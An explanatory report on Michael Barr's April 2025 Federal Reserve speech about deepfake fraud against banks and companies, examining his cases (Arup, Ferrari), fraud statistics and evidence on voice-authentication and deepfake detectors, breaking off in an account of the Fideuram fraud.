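# Michael Barr's April 2025 speech on deepfakes and bank cybersecurity

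## What did Barr say, and how does deepfake fraud work?

On 17 April 2025 Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, gave a speech titled *Deepfakes and the AI Arms Race in Bank Cybersecurity*. A deepfake is audio, video or an image made with AI to imitate a real person, and Barr used the word for those that criminals make to steal. He began by saying that a skilled forger could once pass a bad check by copying a signature, but that a criminal can now copy a whole identity with generative AI, which produces new text, sound, images or video after learning from examples.

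Barr mainly argued that this kind of fraud favours the attacker, so policy should make attacks more expensive and defences cheaper. One of his worries was that generative AI may come to defeat voice authentication, which he said banks often rely on. In voice authentication, a bank identifies a caller by comparing the voice with a stored record of the customer's.

Barr spoke to an audience that knew the subject. The New York Fed (2025), one of the Federal Reserve's regional banks, was hosting its sixth conference on cyber risk to financial stability with Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs (SIPA). Columbia SIPA's *The State-of-the-Field Conference on Cyber Risk to Financial Stability* lists speakers from JPMorgan Chase, Google, Amazon Web Services and FS-ISAC, through which financial firms share information about threats. Barr also held a public conversation with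 the Columbia researcher Patricia Mosser.

American Banker's *Fed's Barr* led with remarks Barr made that day that are not in his prepared text. They were about core providers, the companies that supply the main account and payment software used by many smaller banks. Barr thought these companies were slow to adopt new defences and said the risks were "growing faster than the progress that we've seen".

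### What the speech could and could not do

Barr wrote in the first footnote that the views were his own and not necessarily those of his colleagues on the Board of Governors or the committee that sets interest rates. Fed officials routinely include this disclaimer. It also fits the law, since Section 10 of the Federal Reserve Act gives the Board seven members. The Board may delegate many of its functions to a single member, but a Federal Register notice (2026) restates that it cannot delegate rulemaking or anything that mainly concerns monetary and credit policy.

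A governor acting alone has only narrow powers. As of July 2026, the federal regulation *Functions delegated to Board members or staff* in the eCFR lets a member whom the Chair designates approve amendments to certain enforcement documents that the Board has already approved, and give the Board another 180 days to decide certain applications under the International Banking Act. Neither power concerns deepfakes. On a matter like this one, a governor can vote on Board decisions and speak publicly.

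Barr gave the speech as a Federal Reserve governor, having recently stepped down as Vice Chair for Supervision. The Vice Chair for Supervision develops the Board's policy recommendations on bank regulation and oversees the supervision of banks. The Federal Reserve (2025) had announced on 6 January that Barr would leave that post by 28 February and stay on as a governor; Barr said that a dispute over the position could distract from the Fed's mission. The Board's biography, Federal Reserve History's *Michael S. Barr*, confirms 28 February as the last day. The Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, still gave Barr the old title when it republished the speech on 28 April 2025, while American Banker correctly called Barr the "former" vice chair. Barr's term as governor runs to January 2032, and Campbell (2026), in *Fed's Barr*, was still reporting speeches by Governor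 Barr in June 2026.

The post of Vice Chair for Supervision was vacant on the day of the speech. Michelle Bowman took the oath on 9 June 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Michelle W. Bowman sworn in as Vice Chair for Supervision* (2025). The Chair can temporarily reassign a vacant office's delegated functions, as staff explain in the Federal Reserve's *Frequently Asked Questions on the Board’s Rules Regarding Delegation of Authority* (2025), but those functions never include rulemaking. Barr was therefore making proposals to a Board that had said in January that it did not intend to take up major rules until the Senate confirmed a successor.

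### How software copies a voice or a face

A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person, made from a recording of that person. The recording can be short because developers have already trained the model on many other speakers, so it has learned how written words become sound and how voices differ. The new sample only has to supply the person's own traits, such as pitch, timbre, accent and pacing, which the model applies to whatever words the user wants spoken. Barr said that such models reproduce phrase patterns, tone and inflection, and that a short sample is enough to impersonate a relative in trouble or a wealthy client of a bank.

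*How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article that Barr cited, notes that deepfakes become more realistic as more data is available, which is one reason criminals so often choose public figures. Barr said that the bank customers with the largest online presence are often the most valuable targets and may also have the least patience for security checks.

For video, Barr named one technique, the generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two neural networks against each other. The generator produces fake images, and the discriminator estimates which images in a mix are real and which are fake. Training adjusts the generator when the discriminator identifies a fake, so that later fakes are harder to detect, and adjusts the discriminator when it makes a mistake. Training can stop when the discriminator does no better than guessing.

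Barr called the results "indistinguishable", which is a slight overstatement. Fakes that get past the generator's own discriminator may still be caught by a different detector, or by a person with some other clue.

Barr also said that GANs are "the core technology behind most deepfake systems", citing an undated paper on GANs and a May 2023 report from the security company McAfee. This was already dated when he spoke, since a technical review from three months earlier, *Generating and Detecting Various Types of Fake Image and Audio Content* (2025), describes a gradual shift from GANs to diffusion models, which give higher quality. To train a diffusion model, developers add random noise to real images step by step and train a network to identify the noise. To make a new image, they start from pure noise and use the network to remove it a little at a time. Training doesn't involve a discriminator,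 which makes it more stable, as *Pay Less Attention to Deceptive Artifacts* (2025) notes, and reduces "mode collapse", a failure in which a GAN keeps producing one picture that fools the discriminator.

Later papers go further. *Zero-Shot Visual Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports that diffusion models had begun to outperform GANs in video synthesis and facial animation, and *Ensemble Deep Learning Approaches for AI-Altered Video Detection* (2026) reports that they had gradually replaced GANs as the primary technique for deepfake video. Both papers describe the state of the technology rather than which tools fraudsters use, so criminals may well still use older GAN software. As a description of the leading method, though, Barr's sentence was outdated in 2025 and wrong by 2026, but his economic argument does not depend on it.

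### Arup and Ferrari

Barr told two stories of deepfakes in use, one in which the fraud worked and one in which it failed.

The first case became public in February 2024, when Hong Kong police described a fraud against a multinational company that they did not name. An employee had received video calls from people posing as senior officers, who asked for transfers to bank accounts. By the time police received a report on 29 January, the company had lost about HK$200 million (roughly US$25–26 million) in 15 transfers, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024).

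In May the victim was identified as Arup, a British engineering firm. Dezeen reported that an employee in the Hong Kong office got a message about a "confidential transaction", apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain, and then joined a video conference where the fake officer asked for 15 transfers to five Hong Kong accounts. Prakash (2024), in *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm*, adds that the employee was suspicious at first, that deepfakes of other colleagues were also on the call, and that the fraud came to light when the employee checked with head office. About a week passed between the first contact and the start of the company's inquiries.

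Arup has confirmed much less than this. Its spokesperson told CNN that the firm had notified Hong Kong police in January and that "fake voices and images were used", but would not go into detail during the investigation, according to the article Barr cited, Magramo's *British engineering giant Arup revealed as $25 million deepfake scam victim*. Arup also told Prakash that nobody had compromised its internal systems. It declined to confirm the $25 million loss, according to ENR's *Engineer Arup Is Identified as Deepfake Phishing Scheme Victim*. Barr was right to say "reportedly", because the claim that deepfakes were used comes from the company, the sum comes from a police account that did not name the firm, and the details of the meeting come from the press.

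In July 2024, a Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages that seemed to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, though not from his usual number. The sender mentioned a big acquisition, told the executive to be ready to sign a non-disclosure agreement and asked for the "utmost discretion". A caller then phoned the executive, in a voice with a convincing southern Italian accent. He said he was using a different number because the deal was secret, and that it might run into difficulties connected with China and required a currency hedge.

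The executive noticed faintly mechanical intonations and asked the caller to prove his identity. The caller hung up when asked to name the book Vigna had recommended a few days before, *Decalogue of Complexity* by Alberto Felice De Toni.

*Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question* (Lepido, 2024) is the early report of the incident. Bloomberg's journalists saw the messages, but everything about the call, including the claim that the voice was a deepfake, comes from people who asked not to be named. Ferrari declined to comment. MIT Sloan Management Review, Barr's source, gives the same account without naming a witness. Barr fairly credited the personal question with exposing the fraud, but the executive was already suspicious before asking it, and someone who noticed nothing odd might not have asked.

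Both targets were employees of ordinary companies, and according to the published accounts, no bank mistook a clone for a customer. At Arup, an employee with the authority to make the payments sent the money, so even a perfect check of the sender's identity would not have stopped them. The cases are good evidence that impersonating colleagues can get employees to send, or nearly send, large sums, but they are not evidence for Barr's more specific worry about voice authentication, which was a warning about what may happen.

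### Why the attacker can afford to fail

Barr's speech centres on what he called an asymmetry between fraudsters and companies. Fraudsters can try many approaches on many victims and need only a few to succeed. Another attempt costs them little, and "individual failures matter little". Companies move more slowly because they have to review and test a defence before using it, and a single failure can be very expensive for them.

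Barr gave no formula, but the attacker's half of the argument fits in one line:

expected profit per attempt = pG − c − qF

Here p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, G is the gain if it does, c is the cost of the attempt, q is the chance of punishment, and F is the monetary penalty. A fraudster who cares only about profit continues as long as the result is above zero.

Fraud can be profitable even when almost every attempt fails. Suppose, using invented numbers, that p is 0.1%, G is $10,000, c is $5, and there is no risk of punishment. Each attempt then has an expected gain of $10 and an expected profit of $5. Over 100,000 attempts, the victims' defences stop about 99,900, but the fraudster still makes a profit of about $500,000 and the victims lose about $1 million.

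However, the margin is thin. If p halves to 0.05%, the expected gain falls to $5, which only covers the cost. Doubling c to $10 also eliminates the profit. Raising the attacker's costs can therefore make sense, and an imperfect defence can still be useful.

Raising the cost of an attempt and lowering its chance of success, p, don't always reduce profit equally. Suppose that better software cuts the cost of an attempt from $5 to 10 cents, so profit rises to $9.90. Doubling the cost now reduces profit by only 10 cents, while halving p reduces it by $5. As attacks get cheaper, stopping them depends more on lowering p. Barr was worried that the technology would get cheaper and detection would fail to keep up.

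The economics of a targeted fraud like the one at Arup differ from those of mass calling. If the criminals had thought they had a one-in-a-thousand chance (again an invented figure) of taking $25 million, the attempt would have been worth $25,000 to them, and a few dollars of extra cost would have made no difference. The Ferrari executive reduced p, the chance of success, to zero at no expense by asking a question.

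Barr's proposals ranged from customers' habits to criminal law and addressed every term in the formula. One was that banks should invest more in AI, which Banking Dive focused on when it summed up the speech as advice to fight fire with fire.

| Proposal | Term it acts on |
|---|---|
| Banks: AI checks of face, voice and behaviour, closer review of recipients, staff training | p falls |
| Customers: multi-factor authentication (two or more kinds of proof of identity), confirming odd requests by another route, accepting some friction | p falls |
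| Regulators: updated guidance, work with core providers, attention to research, AI monitoring for fraud | p falls |
| Sharing fraud data and reporting incidents promptly | c rises, as a trick that fails at one bank stops working at others |
| Action against upstream organisations that benefit from the crime | c rises, as tools and services become harder to get |
| Stronger anti-money-laundering laws and freezing of assets | G falls, as criminals keep less of what they take |
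| More spending on enforcement, cooperation between countries, consistent laws | q rises |
| Heavier penalties for fraud with generative AI | F rises |

Barr's other aim is to make defence cheaper. The formula has no term for this because it covers only the attacker, but cheaper defence affects p, because a small bank that can afford a better check will stop more attempts. Barr later told a conference of community bankers that fraud-fighting tools had become less expensive as more firms sold them, according to Banking Dive. That was more hopeful than his April remarks about core providers.

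The last two rows of the table depend on each other because q is multiplied by F. If fraudsters run no risk of punishment, a longer sentence changes nothing. In the invented example, a one in 100,000 chance of punishment per attempt would cancel the $5 profit if the criminal considered the penalty as bad as losing $500,000. Barr put no numbers on p, c or q, so the speech doesn't show whether real fraudsters face even that much risk. Its deepfake statistics count attempts, or companies that reported one, so they can't be used to work out how often an attempt succeeds.

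## How well do his fraud figures hold up?

Barr used three statistics to show the scale of the threat. He said that deepfake attacks had increased twentyfold in three years, that over 10 percent of companies had reported deepfake fraud attempts, and that estimates of the cost of cyber incidents ran from 1 to 10 percent of global GDP. His footnotes give a source for each figure, but none of the sources measures quite what a listener would have assumed.

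### The twentyfold increase in attacks

This figure comes from Signicat, a European company that sells identity checks to banks and other businesses, and so benefits when they worry about deepfakes. Barr cited a press release of 20 February 2025, reproduced in Treasury Today's *Fraud attempts with deepfakes have increased by 2137%* (2025). In it, a Signicat executive says that deepfakes rose from 0.1% of "all fraud attempts we detected" three years earlier to around 6.5%, an increase of 2,137%.

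The figure is deepfakes' share of the fraud that one company, Signicat, caught. That share can rise because criminals use more deepfakes, because other kinds of fraud become rarer, or because Signicat gets better at spotting fakes. Deepfakes that fooled its systems aren't in the data.

The figures are also inconsistent with each other. A rise of 2,137% means multiplying by 1 + 21.37, or about 22.4, which Barr reasonably rounded to twenty. But going from 0.1% to 6.5% is a factor of 65. For a factor of 22.4, the starting share would have to be about 0.29%. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, since even a starting share of 0.15% gives a factor of 43.

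The number of attacks is a different quantity again. The study behind the press release, Signicat's *The Battle Against AI-driven Identity Fraud*, puts the rise in all fraud attempts over the same three years at 80%, so a constant share would already mean 1.8 times as many deepfakes. The 2,137% could be a rise in the share or in the number, and the results differ a lot:

| Assumption | Starting share | Growth in share | Growth in number |
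|---|---|---|---|
| The published shares are right | 0.1% | 65 times | 117 times |
| 2,137% is the rise in the share | 0.29% | 22.4 times | 40 times |
| 2,137% is the rise in the number | 0.52% | 12.4 times | 22.4 times |

Barr said that attacks increased twentyfold, which fits only the last row. Signicat's wording suggests that the figure refers to the share. If so, the number of deepfakes it detected grew faster than Barr said. The growth is steep on any reading, though from a very small base.

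Surfshark's *Deepfakes cost billions as incidents hit 114 countries* (2026) provides one rough check from outside Signicat. It uses three public databases to count deepfake incidents reported in the news. Surfshark, which also sells security products, found 19 incidents in 2021 and 399 in 2024, a 21-fold increase. The close match with Signicat's figure is probably luck, because most of Surfshark's incidents aren't fraud and the count also rises when journalists become more interested in deepfakes. Still, Surfshark's count makes it less likely that the growth is purely an artefact of Signicat's detection software.

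Barr's "last three years" had also ended some time before he spoke, as Fintech News Switzerland dates Signicat's two shares to 2021 and 2024. Entrust (2025), which also sells identity checks, reported that deepfaked selfies rose 58% in 2025. Signicat's 22.4-fold increase over three years would average about 180% a year. The two companies have different customers and count different things, so Entrust's lower figure is only weak evidence of a slowdown.

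Signicat's study also contains a survey, which is easy to confuse with its detection data. The polling firm Censuswide questioned 1,206 fraud decision-makers at banks, insurers, payment providers and fintechs in seven European countries. On average, they estimated that 42.5% of the fraud attempts they detected used AI. Barr sensibly left out this figure. It is an average of guesses, though Signicat's *42.5% of fraud attempts are now AI-driven* (2024) presents it as a finding about fraud, and only 32% of the respondents had heard of deepfake impersonation as a technique.

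The survey might have helped estimate the chance that an attempt succeeds, which the speech doesn't give, but Signicat defines its key figure in two ways. In the summary, 29% is the share of AI-driven attempts that succeed, while in a chart it is the share of successful frauds that used AI. If the chart is right, AI featured in 42.5% of attempts but only 29% of successes, so attempts with AI succeeded a little over half as often as the rest. Yet Signicat concludes in the same study that AI-driven fraud is as effective as traditional fraud. Neither version of the figure is safe to use in the attacker's profit formula.

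### Over 10 percent of companies

The second figure comes from a small survey of American executives. *1 in 10 Executives Say Their Companies Have Already Faced Deepfake Threats* (Brooks, 2024) reports a web survey that business.com, a site offering advice to business owners, ran in May 2024. Its 244 respondents were all chief executives, other top executives, presidents or vice presidents. Ten percent of them is about 24 people.

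Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, and Brooks does not explain how business.com found its respondents. The respondents' companies had a median annual profit of $450,000, so the typical one was a small business, unlike a bank or Arup.

Only 3% of the respondents, about seven people, said that a deepfake attack had targeted their company in the past year. This is hard to reconcile with the twentyfold increase. If attacks were multiplying that fast, most companies that had ever faced one should have faced it recently. Some respondents may have used "deepfake" loosely when asked whether they had ever faced an attack, or may have overlooked deepfakes in the long list of frauds given with the question about the past year.

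The survey's figure could also be too low. Another 10 percent of respondents did not know whether anyone had targeted their company with a deepfake, and about a quarter had little or no familiarity with the technology.

Barr added that companies had taken few steps to reduce the risk. Brooks supports this, although one passage of the article reports that 61% of executives had set up no protocols for deepfake risks, and another that 80% of companies lacked them. Only 5% said they had fully put preventive measures in place. Barr's sentence summarizes the article fairly, but the article is weak evidence about companies in general and says almost nothing about banks.

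### The cost of cyber incidents

Barr cited chapter 3 of the International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* for October 2024 as the source for the range of 1 to 10 percent of global GDP. The range is in chapter 3 of the April edition, where Barbosa, Chen and colleagues take it from two outside publications, one by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in 2020 and one by the data company Statista in 2022. The range covers the direct and indirect costs of all cyber incidents, of which deepfakes are a small part.

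World output is roughly $100 trillion a year, so the estimates run from about $1 trillion to about $10 trillion, a tenfold range that is a sign of how little anyone knows. Barbosa and colleagues also give a figure based on recorded cases, in which firms had reported almost $28 billion in direct losses since 2020. Over about four years that is $7 billion a year, or 0.007% of world output. The lowest estimate is more than 100 times as large.

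Part of the gap comes from how losses are defined. Direct losses include ransoms, fines and income lost while systems are down. Indirect losses, such as damage to reputation, lower productivity and extra spending on security, are much harder to measure. Firms also hide incidents to protect their reputations, and many countries don't require them to report. The true cost is therefore very likely above $28 billion, as Barbosa and colleagues say, but nothing in the chapter shows that it reaches 1 percent of GDP, let alone 10.

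The chapter also gives a figure closer to Barr's subject, the $2.5 billion of direct losses from cyber incidents that financial firms reported between 2020 and early 2024. This figure too excludes unreported losses, and it covers every kind of cyber incident.

In April, Barr described the range correctly. Six months later, in *Community Banking*, Barr (2025) said that cybercrime's costs had "already grown from 1 percent to 10 percent" of world output. He thus presented a range of differing estimates as a tenfold increase over time, a trend that does not appear in the IMF chapter. The footnote cites the same sources as in April, so the change looks like a redrafting error. In the same speech, he was more careful with the Signicat figure, attributing the twentyfold increase to "one source".

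### What the FBI counted

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, is a better starting point for American losses. For the first time, the report includes a separate count of AI-related complaints. People filed 22,364 of them in 2025 and reported losses of $893 million. Complaints of all kinds came to just over a million, with losses of $20.9 billion, so AI-related cases made up 2.2% of complaints and 4.3% of losses.

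The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". This can make the total too low, because a victim who never suspects that a voice was synthetic won't mention AI. Qasim, who examines banks' technology for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, gives this reason for calling the figure "likely conservative" in *Securing digital financial assets from AI-driven fraud, a shared mission*. The total also leaves out the many victims who don't complain to the FBI at all.

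The same definition can also make the total too high. Someone who lost money in a fake fund that advertised an AI trading program could fit it, even if the criminals used no AI. So could someone who wrongly guessed that a chatbot had written an email. The whole loss then counts as AI-related, including money the criminals would have stolen without AI.

The FBI argues that losses to AI-related investment scams are undercounted. It compares the $632 million lost in these scams with the more than $8 billion lost in all investment scams, and takes the difference as a sign that many victims don't realise AI was involved. That may be true, but the comparison doesn't show it, because some of the scams in the larger total presumably involved no AI.

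As a measure of deepfakes the total is too broad in any case, since it includes chatbots that write emails and romantic messages. Investment scams account for 71% of the money. The categories closest to Barr's examples are much smaller:

- **Business email compromise**, in which criminals trick a company into sending a payment, as at Arup, had 135 AI-related complaints and $30 million in losses. That is 1% of all losses from this type of fraud, and only slightly more than the sum Arup reportedly lost in one case.
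- **Distress scams**, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, cost victims just over $5 million.
- **Identity theft** had 460 AI-related complaints and $1.6 million in losses.

These amounts are probably more understated than the overall total, because the breakdown by type of crime covers only 13,496 of the 22,364 complaints and about $799 million of the $893 million. Customers whose banks reimburse them may also have no loss to report. None of the FBI's categories isolates cases in which a deepfake of a customer fooled a bank.

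The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, tries to correct for unreported crimes. According to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), the group estimates the true cost of online crime in 2025 at $148.2 billion, including $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud. Both figures are about seven times the FBI's. The group seems to have applied the same multiplier to everything, so its estimates don't show whether victims report AI fraud more or less often than other fraud.

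### The $1.1 billion figure

Richardson (2026) gives a larger figure in *Boards aren’t ready for the AI age*, an opinion article in Fortune. It states that deepfake fraud took $1.1 billion from "U.S. corporate accounts" in 2025, up from $360 million in 2024. The article names no source, but both amounts match those in a study Surfshark (2026) published five weeks earlier.

Euronews (2026) reported Surfshark's figure as a worldwide total, not an American one. IT-Online reported that 80% of the losses came from scams in which criminals impersonated famous people to promote fake investments. The victims of those scams are mostly members of the public who saw a video on social media, rather than companies.

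Surfshark's November 2026 update rules out Richardson's version. In it, losses from 2020 to September 2026 total $705 million for all deepfake fraud in the United States and $545 million for corporate deepfake fraud worldwide. Both totals are below $1.1 billion, even though they cover almost seven years.

Such totals are also unstable. In the update, Surfshark puts worldwide losses in 2025 at $2.52 billion, more than double its January figure for the same year, and lowers its 2024 figure from $360 million to $335 million. Surfshark can only count losses that news reports mention, so a few very large cases can change a year's total.

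Whether losses rose or fell in 2026 depends on which periods are compared. Surfshark emphasises that losses in the 12 months to September 2026 were 55% higher than in the previous 12 months. But more than half of the later total, $1.26 billion, was lost in the last quarter of 2025. Losses in the first nine months of 2026 were $972 million, 23% lower than the total of about $1.26 billion for the same months of 2025, and they fell in each successive quarter of 2026. The number of incidents of all kinds still rose by 24% over those nine months, though by only 3% in the third quarter. Later reports may push the recent figures up, as they did for 2025.

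Surfshark separately counts one kind of fraud that resembles what Barr feared. It found 25 cases since 2020 in which criminals used AI-generated images or videos to get past identity checks, open victims' accounts or borrow in their names, with losses of $276 million. These cases are evidence that deepfakes can defeat automated checks, but they involve faces, and the category does not include cloned voices used against a bank's voice authentication.

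## Would the defences he recommended to banks and customers work?

Recorded frauds provide little evidence about voice authentication, so most of the evidence on Barr's advice comes from laboratory tests. These tests suggest his advice works best where a criminal has to get past a separate check, and worst where it relies on a person or program to recognise a fake.

### How a bank recognises a voice

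When a customer enrols, software turns a recording of their speech into a list of numbers that describes the voice, and the bank stores the list. On a later call, the software makes a second list from the caller's speech and calculates how similar the two are. A common measure is cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1. The bank accepts the caller if the score reaches a threshold it has set.

Any threshold leads to two kinds of mistake. A false acceptance lets in somebody else, and a false rejection turns away the real customer. Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections.

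A voice authentication system that rarely accepts ordinary impostors, who speak in their own voices, may still accept clones, because cloning software is designed to reproduce the traits the system measures.

In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026), Hong, Jiang and colleagues from Hong Kong Polytechnic University and the Chinese bank WeBank tested a voice authentication system against cloned voices. They set the threshold to accept only 0.01% of ordinary impostors. They then cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three open-source programs, using 20 minutes of speech from each person. The system accepted 43% of the clones from the least successful program and 83% of those from the most successful.

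Raising the threshold enough to stop most of the clones made by the most successful program would also turn away many real customers. Those clones scored 0.68 on average, and two genuine recordings of the same person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8.

The test doesn't show how often a clone would fool a real bank. The abstract refers to commercial systems, but the researchers trained the system themselves on public data. Twenty minutes of speech is much more than the "short sample" Barr mentioned, although public figures have often put that much online. Still, the result supports Barr's warning that voice checks may become vulnerable, and suggests that a bank shouldn't accept a voice match alone as proof of identity.

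### Matching a voice and detecting a fake

Barr warned that the voice checks banks use may fail, and then recommended "voice analysis" as a defence. These statements are compatible because software can analyse a voice for two different purposes. Speaker matching estimates whether the voice is the customer's, while synthesis detection estimates whether a machine produced it. A good clone passes speaker matching but may still contain traces of synthesis. A human impostor's voice is real, so of the two tests only speaker matching could catch it.

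A bank that relies on voices therefore needs both. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) proposes combining them by checking a suspect recording against reference samples of the supposed speaker.

Synthesis detectors often fail on fakes unlike the ones in their training data. Hong and colleagues also tested a detector and measured its equal error rate, the error rate at the setting where it misses fakes and wrongly flags real speech equally often. The rate was 0.83% for clones from the programs used in training, but 24.84% on a small set of 326 clips that included speech from eight unfamiliar systems. Background noise also increased errors, to a rate of 16.24%, though training on noisy recordings reduced that to 2.55%.

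Detectors also do much worse on fakes from real life than on academic test sets. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected material that people had flagged as possibly fake in 2024, including 56.5 hours of audio in 42 languages. One measure of performance was AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random fake higher than a random real clip. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Three open-source audio detectors had AUCs of 0.99 to 1.00 on the test sets in their original publications, but 0.43 to 0.58 on the new material.

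The best commercial audio detector did far better. It classified about 89% of the clips correctly and caught 84% of the fakes, and 89% of the clips it flagged were fake. Together, these figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 7% of the real clips.

That result may overstate how well commercial detectors work, because such detectors helped to label some of the clips. When the researchers could not trace a clip's origin, they labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors agreed. However, people tended to submit clips that were hard to judge, so these were probably harder than average. The commercial products date from December 2024, and both detectors and fakes have changed since then.

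None of these tests used a bank's phone line. Phone networks cut off high and low frequencies and compress the rest, which can distort the traces that detectors look for. *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (2025) describes test data that begins to address this problem, made by feeding fakes into phone calls or playing them through a loudspeaker. The testing company Podonos has released phone-quality versions of its 4,524 clips but had published no results for them by November 2026, according to *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper about one vendor's detector.

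### Why a flag should lead to another check

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. In a hypothetical example, a bank receives a million calls, 100 of which use a cloned voice. If its detector catches 90% of the clones and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine calls, it flags 90 cloned calls and about 10,000 genuine ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
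| Cloned voices | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Genuine calls | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All calls | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than 1% of the flagged calls are fraudulent. If the bank refused every flagged caller, it would turn away 111 genuine customers for each criminal it stopped.

The flag is still useful because it lets the bank concentrate on 1% of its calls. About one in 112 of those is fraudulent, compared with one in 10,000 of all calls. The bank could ring those 10,089 customers on the numbers it has on file, which would clear nearly all the genuine callers and expose most of the clones. It would still need its ordinary checks for everyone else, because ten clones were not flagged.

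The detector in this example is better than those in the tests. With the commercial detector's figures from *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, the bank would catch 84 clones and flag about 70,000 genuine calls. A bank can adjust a detector to raise fewer false alarms, but it will then miss more fakes. Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, found this with a detector made by their own company, BitMind. When they set it to flag only 1% of real videos, it caught 24% of the fakes in the same collection. They tested videos rather than phone calls, but the trade-off is the same.

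Barr was right to propose that banks flag a suspicious identity or transaction "for further review using other verification". He was less convincing about how banks would decide what to flag. He described techniques that estimate the probability of AI use from "underlying metadata", meaning information attached to a recording, such as what software made it. Criminals can remove metadata from a file, and a live call may carry little of it. The detectors in these tests instead analyse the sound or picture itself.

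### Can people hear the difference?

Barr also recommended up-to-date training for bank staff. Training people to listen for fakes is unlikely to achieve much.

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 American speakers and recruited 604 listeners. About half the listeners judged whether two clips were of the same person, without knowing that some voices might be artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, they said it was the same person about 80% of the time. The other listeners judged whether single clips were real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

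A larger study found that people have become more suspicious of real voices without getting better at spotting fake ones. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people who played an online listening game with fakes from 138 systems. Players recognised 71.2% of the fakes, against 72.9% in a similar study from 2021. Accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Players did worst on fakes from commercial services, recognising 61.3% of them.

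Players saw the right answer after every clip, so the game also tested a simple form of training. Accuracy was 67% in the first five rounds and 71% among people who had played more than 15, and it stopped improving after about 20. Some of that small gain may have come from weaker players giving up.

In both experiments where listeners had to tell real clips from fake ones, about half the clips were fake, whereas nearly all of a bank's callers are genuine. The listeners also didn't know the speakers. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests that clones may be less convincing to people who know the original voice well, such as partners and friends. Even so, a bank would do better to train its staff to follow a procedure, such as calling back before changing a customer's details, whether or not the caller sounds real.

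### Faces and habits

Facial recognition has much the same weakness as voice authentication. The software compares a new image with a stored one, so a good deepfake of the customer's face can match. A bank therefore needs a way to tell whether the new image is real, and many detectors are poor at this. In *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, Pirogov and Artemev (2025) made more than 500,000 high-quality deepfake images and found that fewer than half of the detectors they tested had an AUC above 0.6. Ordinary image compression could make detection significantly worse.

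Behavioural biometrics, which recognises customers by habits such as typing rhythm or how they hold a phone, is more promising against clones in one respect, because a recording of someone's voice doesn't show how they type. But Barr cited no test of the method, and it has a gap when a criminal persuades the real customer to make a payment, since the typing is then the customer's own. It also can't help much when someone phones the bank from an unfamiliar device.

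### Checking the recipient and slowing the payment

Barr pointed out that a bank can check the recipient of a payment as well as the sender. This may be his most useful advice to banks, because checking the recipient can work even when the sender is genuine but deceived, as at Arup. The bank can check whether the customer has paid the account before, whether the amount and destination are unusual, and whether other payments to the account look suspicious. If something seems wrong, it can hold the payment and investigate.

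Recipient checks have limits too. The sending bank may know little about an account at another bank, and the account may be in the name of a plausible company that criminals control. Unusual payments are much more common than fraudulent ones, so the base-rate problem applies here too, and most alerts for unusual payments will be false alarms. As with a suspicious voice, an alert is a reason to ask questions before sending the money.

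For customers, Barr recommended multi-factor authentication. Suppose a voice clone passes the voice check 56% of the time, as clones from one of the programs in Hong and colleagues' test did, and a criminal has a 5% chance (a figure invented for illustration) of also getting the code sent to the customer's phone. If the two are independent, the criminal passes both checks only 2.8% of the time. They may not be independent, because a criminal who can imitate a bank employee may be able to talk the customer into reading out the code. Multi-factor authentication also doesn't stop customers from logging in themselves and sending money to a criminal.

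A separate-channel check helps in that situation. A customer who gets an urgent call from a relative can hang up and ring the relative's usual number, without having to judge whether the first voice was real. The customer has to choose the channel, though, because calling a number the caller supplied provides no protection. The Ferrari executive's question about a book worked in a similar way, since it tested what the caller knew rather than how he sounded.

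These precautions take time, which is why Barr asked customers to accept "a little friction". Delaying every payment would annoy millions of people to stop a few frauds. Banks can annoy fewer people by delaying only payments that are large, unusual or going to a new recipient.

### The Fideuram fraud

A February 2026 fraud against Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's Intesa Sanpaolo, tests this advice. Criminals stole €95 million, according to two people familiar with the matter quoted in Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026). Both banks declined to comment. The newspaper Corriere della Sera broke the story, and the other Italian reports are based on its account.

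The criminals first posed as Intesa's chief executive, Carlo Messina, in a WhatsApp message to Fideuram's then chairman, Paolo Molesini. They asked for urgent transfers for a deal abroad and said technical problems prevented Intesa from paying directly, according to Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026). A caller posing as a senior lawyer then confirmed the request. Molesini knew the lawyer personally and thought he recognised the voice, which the criminals had reportedly cloned. Emails that seemed to come from the lawyer's firm supplied the account details.

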